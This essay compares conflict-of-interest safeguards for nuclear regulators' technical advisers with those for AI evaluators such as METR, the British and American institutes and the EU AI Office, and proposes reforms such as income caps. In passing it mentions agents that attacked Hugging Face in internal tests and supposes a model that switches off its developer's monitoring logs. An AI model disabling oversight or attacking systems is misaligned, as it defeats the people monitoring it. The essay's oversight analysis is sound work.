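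The ban still leaves some conflicts to judgement. A professor might own shares in a developer, or run a university laboratory that a developer funds. She would have to declare either interest, but the ban mentions only employment and contracts, and the laboratory's contract would probably be with her university. The EU AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for managing such conflicts. If the Office excludes her from questions about that developer, publishing that decision with her declaration would help.

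### The British and American institutes

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ their own testers, much as the American nuclear regulator does. But they belong to government departments for technology and commerce, not to regulators, and can't force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Because access depends on the developer's consent, even a civil servant who has never taken a developer's money has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

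Staff move between AI companies and government evaluators in both directions. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. The law that makes it a crime for NRC inspectors to work on matters affecting their own investments also covers CAISI's employees. British civil servants have to declare relevant interests, and some need approval for jobs they take after leaving. Few private evaluators have rules as enforceable as these.

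Both governments also want their AI industries to grow. In 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that covered economic opportunities as well as safety. The American government told CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The IAEA says that close links with an organisation that promotes nuclear technology can create a conflict of interest, and a government AI tester can have the same problem inside its own department.

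AISI has its own support organisations. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a notice on the British government's procurement website, Find Tender, records a July 2025 contract for outside help with research and evaluations. AISI therefore has to screen its suppliers for ties to developers, just as a nuclear regulator screens a TSO for ties to a licensee.

### METR's dual position

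METR has a contract with the AI Office to support the Office's methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. It therefore advises a regulator about companies whose cooperation it needs for free tokens and access to unreleased models.

METR depends more on the cooperation than on the contract. The contract provides a small part of its income, and donors could replace that money. METR's *Featured Research* page lists 22 risk assessments, of which 19 involved a partnership with a company. The other three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download.

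Adan and colleagues treat money and credits differently for a similar reason. In their framework, an evaluator controls a charitable grant while it lasts, but has only partial control over credits that a provider can withdraw.

METR has also advised developers on their safety policies, and says many of them have adopted policies based on an approach it prototyped. If the AI Office asked METR whether those policies were adequate, METR would partly be judging its own approach. The AI Office could still ask METR to explain the approach, but someone else should decide whether it works.

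The IAEA recommends that a TSO tell its regulator in advance about any work for a licensee. METR would find this difficult. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model may know which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules help keep the developer's secrets from METR employees who advise the AI Office, but they could also stop METR from telling the AI Office about a new tie to a developer when it arises. METR could avoid this by asking each developer, before the work starts, for permission to tell the AI Office that the assessment exists.

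METR shares its methods and test tasks widely among its staff, so it separates people more than tools. If the AI Office adopted the same methods, a weakness in them could mislead both METR and the regulator. Nuclear reviewers have this problem when they use the same computer code as a licensee.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and require the developer to give access. These experts wouldn't need the developer's invitation, although the developer could still exclude them from other projects.

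### Six points of comparison

| Point | TSO advising a nuclear regulator | AI evaluator under a private contract | AI evaluator advising the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Regulator | Usually the developer | European Commission |
| Power to compel information | Regulator has it | None | Commission has it for models on the EU market |
| Power to stop the activity | Regulator can refuse a licence or shut a plant | Developer decides | Commission can restrict or recall a model |
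| Technical standards | Detailed, often with numerical limits | Few, and often the developer's own | Contractors are helping to write them |
| Speed of change | Plants run for decades | New models within months | Models change several times during a contract |
| Outside review | IRRS missions, at the country's request | No regular system | No equivalent of an IRRS mission |

American law guarantees nuclear inspectors the kind of access that AI developers have only promised evaluators. Charnock and colleagues cite the NRC's inspection rule, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, as one precedent for on-site assessment of AI. The rule requires a licensee to provide office space for resident inspectors and give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. A plant manager who dislikes an inspector can't end the arrangement, whereas an AI developer can decline to renew an embedded evaluator's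 contract.

Nuclear regulators can also stop an activity earlier than AI regulators can. A company needs a licence before it starts a reactor, so an unresolved question can delay the start. An AI developer doesn't need a licence to release a model, though the Commission can require it to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability in Europe. The Commission would probably struggle to stop a company from using an unreleased model inside its American offices. This gap matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal tests.

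Numerical standards leave less room for bias. The NRC generally limits the temperature of the metal tubes around reactor fuel to 1,204°C in accidents where the reactor loses its cooling water. A reviewer who calculates 1,230°C may be tempted to adjust an assumption, but she can't call that result acceptable. An AI evaluator who finds that a model helps with some steps of a cyberattack might have to decide whether to call the help "limited" or "substantial", and a wish to be invited back could easily affect that choice.

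AI standards are improving slowly. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the first guidance document from an international network of government institutes. The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. This should make poor testing easier to recognise, but evaluators will still need agreed limits before they can say a model has failed.

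The speed of AI development makes screening harder. The European Code's example of a reasonable search for an evaluator is a public call lasting 20 business days, four times as long as SecureBio and OpenAI allowed for the test of Astra. A regulator couldn't wait until a new model was ready to start screening, so it would have to approve evaluators in advance and keep their declarations up to date.

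Some conflicts of interest fade sooner in AI than in the nuclear setting because AI models change faster. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. If a researcher left OpenAI at the start of that period and waited a year before evaluating its models, much of her work there would have been replaced, though she might still own shares in the company and have friends there.

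Serious reactor accidents are rare, so a lenient nuclear reviewer may never be proved wrong. But millions of people may use an AI model within weeks of its release, and some will look for the weaknesses an evaluator said were minor. A public record of evaluators' predictions and later incidents could show which evaluators tend to be too lenient. Such a record would be less useful for rare catastrophes, the main concern of evaluators such as METR.

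Outside review of the arrangements themselves has barely begun in AI. The British government commissioned a review of AISI's risk assessment methods and chose the supplier without a competition, citing technical reasons in the procurement notice (Find a Tender, *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, 2025). There may well have been only one suitable reviewer. Still, a government gets less independent scrutiny when it picks and pays the reviewer of its own institute than when it hosts 19 foreign regulators.

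The institutes' joint tests allow some comparison between countries. But Adan and colleagues found that participants had very different roles, and they cite the AI Office as a body that ran tests designed by others. Running someone else's test is useful practice, but a regulator also needs staff who can tell when a test measures the wrong thing. Without them, it would depend on its contractors' judgement, much as a nuclear regulator without retained capability does.

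### Where the contrast is weaker

The two fields differ less clearly in whom the experts work for than on the other points. Slovenian licensees hire their own assessors, VTT works for both the Finnish regulator and the utilities, and ČEZ controls a Czech research centre that has advised the regulator. SecureBio is in a similar position to VTT because it works for both the Commission and developers. In both fields, a small number of experts serve whichever clients need them.

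Legal powers are also less useful if a regulator lacks the skill or the will to use them. A nuclear regulator can demand every document behind a safety case and still miss a doubtful assumption in it. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it has had little time to show how firmly it will do so.

Even a TSO with strong commercial ties reports to a regulator that can refuse permission, whereas most AI evaluators, including those with no commercial ties, report to a developer that can go ahead whatever they find.

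### One serious fault in both systems

Suppose a research institute receives €6 million a year, €2 million of it from a power company. The nuclear regulator wants the institute to review the company's plan to raise a reactor's output. An AI evaluator also receives €6 million a year, €2 million of it from a developer whose new model it is about to test.

The institute must declare to the regulator any work it does for the power company before the review starts. The regulator can ask how much the company pays and what the work involves. The AI developer already knows how much it pays its evaluator, but the public may learn only that it paid something. If the developer has signed the European Code, it must tell the AI Office why it chose the evaluator. The AI Office could then ask whether getting a third of its income from the developer makes the evaluator financially dependent.

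The regulator can replace the institute if it finds the tie too serious. If no other expert is available, the IAEA's rules let the regulator use the institute under close monitoring. For AI, usually only the developer can replace the evaluator, and it may do so because of a conflict of interest or because it disliked the last report. If the evaluator worked for the AI Office instead, the Commission could replace it.

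During the work, an engineer at the institute discovers that a backup pump would start too late in one kind of accident. A tester at the AI evaluator discovers that the model can switch off the logging the developer uses to monitor it. Both know that their employer could lose a third of its income. The power company can't dismiss the institute from the review, but it can cancel its own contracts with the institute. If an average specialist costs €150,000 a year, the lost income would pay for about 13 jobs.

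The nuclear engineer has somewhat more support than the AI tester. If the contract divides the work into stages, the regulator's specialist may see the early calculations and ask about the pump. The institute should also keep a record of the engineer's view if her managers disagree with it. The AI tester's only readers outside her own organisation may be the developer's staff. If she decides the fault is too uncertain to include, nobody else may notice.

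If the institute reports the fault, the regulator receives the finding directly, and the power company can dispute it but can't remove it. If the AI evaluator reports it, the developer sees the finding before the public does and may have a good reason to hide how the model switched off the records, since other agents or attackers could copy the method. The published report might therefore mention only a weakness in monitoring. Under the European Code, the AI Office should receive the evaluator's report as far as confidentiality allows.

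The regulator can refuse the increase in output until the company replaces the pump. The developer decides for itself whether to delay the model. If it releases the model in Europe, the Commission can investigate and require changes. AISI and CAISI could urge the developer to wait but could not force it to.

Under the nuclear system, the institute still has a financial reason to keep quiet about a fault. The system's main advantages are that someone else has a chance to find the fault and that the company can't ignore it once it is in the report.

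### What AI evaluation could borrow

Evaluators could adopt some safeguards from the nuclear setting on their own. They could assign different staff to public clients and developers, keep a record of staff disagreements and tell each public client about their work for developers. They could also publish the share of their income that comes from each developer and cap it. With a cap of 10%, the evaluator in the example would get at most €600,000 from the developer, enough to fund four specialists rather than 13. The evaluator could probably survive losing that income, though the loss would still hurt.

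A cap would be hard to meet for a new evaluator with only two or three customers. The evaluator could start with a higher limit and publish a date for lowering it. Strict rules would also be easier to keep if evaluators adopted them together, for example through a revised AEF-1, because a developer would then have fewer lenient evaluators to choose from.

The AI Office could strengthen its next contracts by borrowing the Czech regulator's requirement that advisers get written consent before they make contracts with companies under review. It could also publish its reasons whenever it uses an adviser with a serious conflict, as the NRC must. These changes would not need a new law, but officials would have to understand the work well enough to decide when an exception is safe.

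Other safeguards need a regulator with legal powers. An evaluator can't prevent a developer from choosing a competitor, force the developer to provide missing records or stop a dangerous release. It also can't guarantee that an authority will see findings the developer wants to remove. In Europe, the Commission has some of these powers, though developers still choose their own evaluators under the Code. An American evaluator must rely mostly on contracts, voluntary promises and the laws of a few states.

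The schedule of nuclear peer reviews would suit AI poorly. Countries plan IRRS missions years ahead and repeat them about once a decade. On that schedule, most of the AI models and perhaps some of the evaluators covered by the first review would no longer exist by the second. A peer review of AI evaluators would have to be smaller and take place every year or two.

Using separate tools is also harder for AI evaluators. A TSO can sometimes check a licensee's calculation with a different computer code, while an AI evaluator has to test the developer's own model, often on the developer's own computers. The evaluator can write its own test questions and use its own scoring software, but it still has to trust that the developer has provided the right version of the model.

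Of the IAEA's advice, the suggestion to look abroad when every expert at home has a conflict would probably help least with AI. A Czech regulator worried about ČEZ's influence can hire a foreign institute that has never worked for ČEZ. A European authority worried about OpenAI's influence gains much less by hiring a foreign evaluator, because that evaluator probably also needs OpenAI's permission to test its unreleased models.
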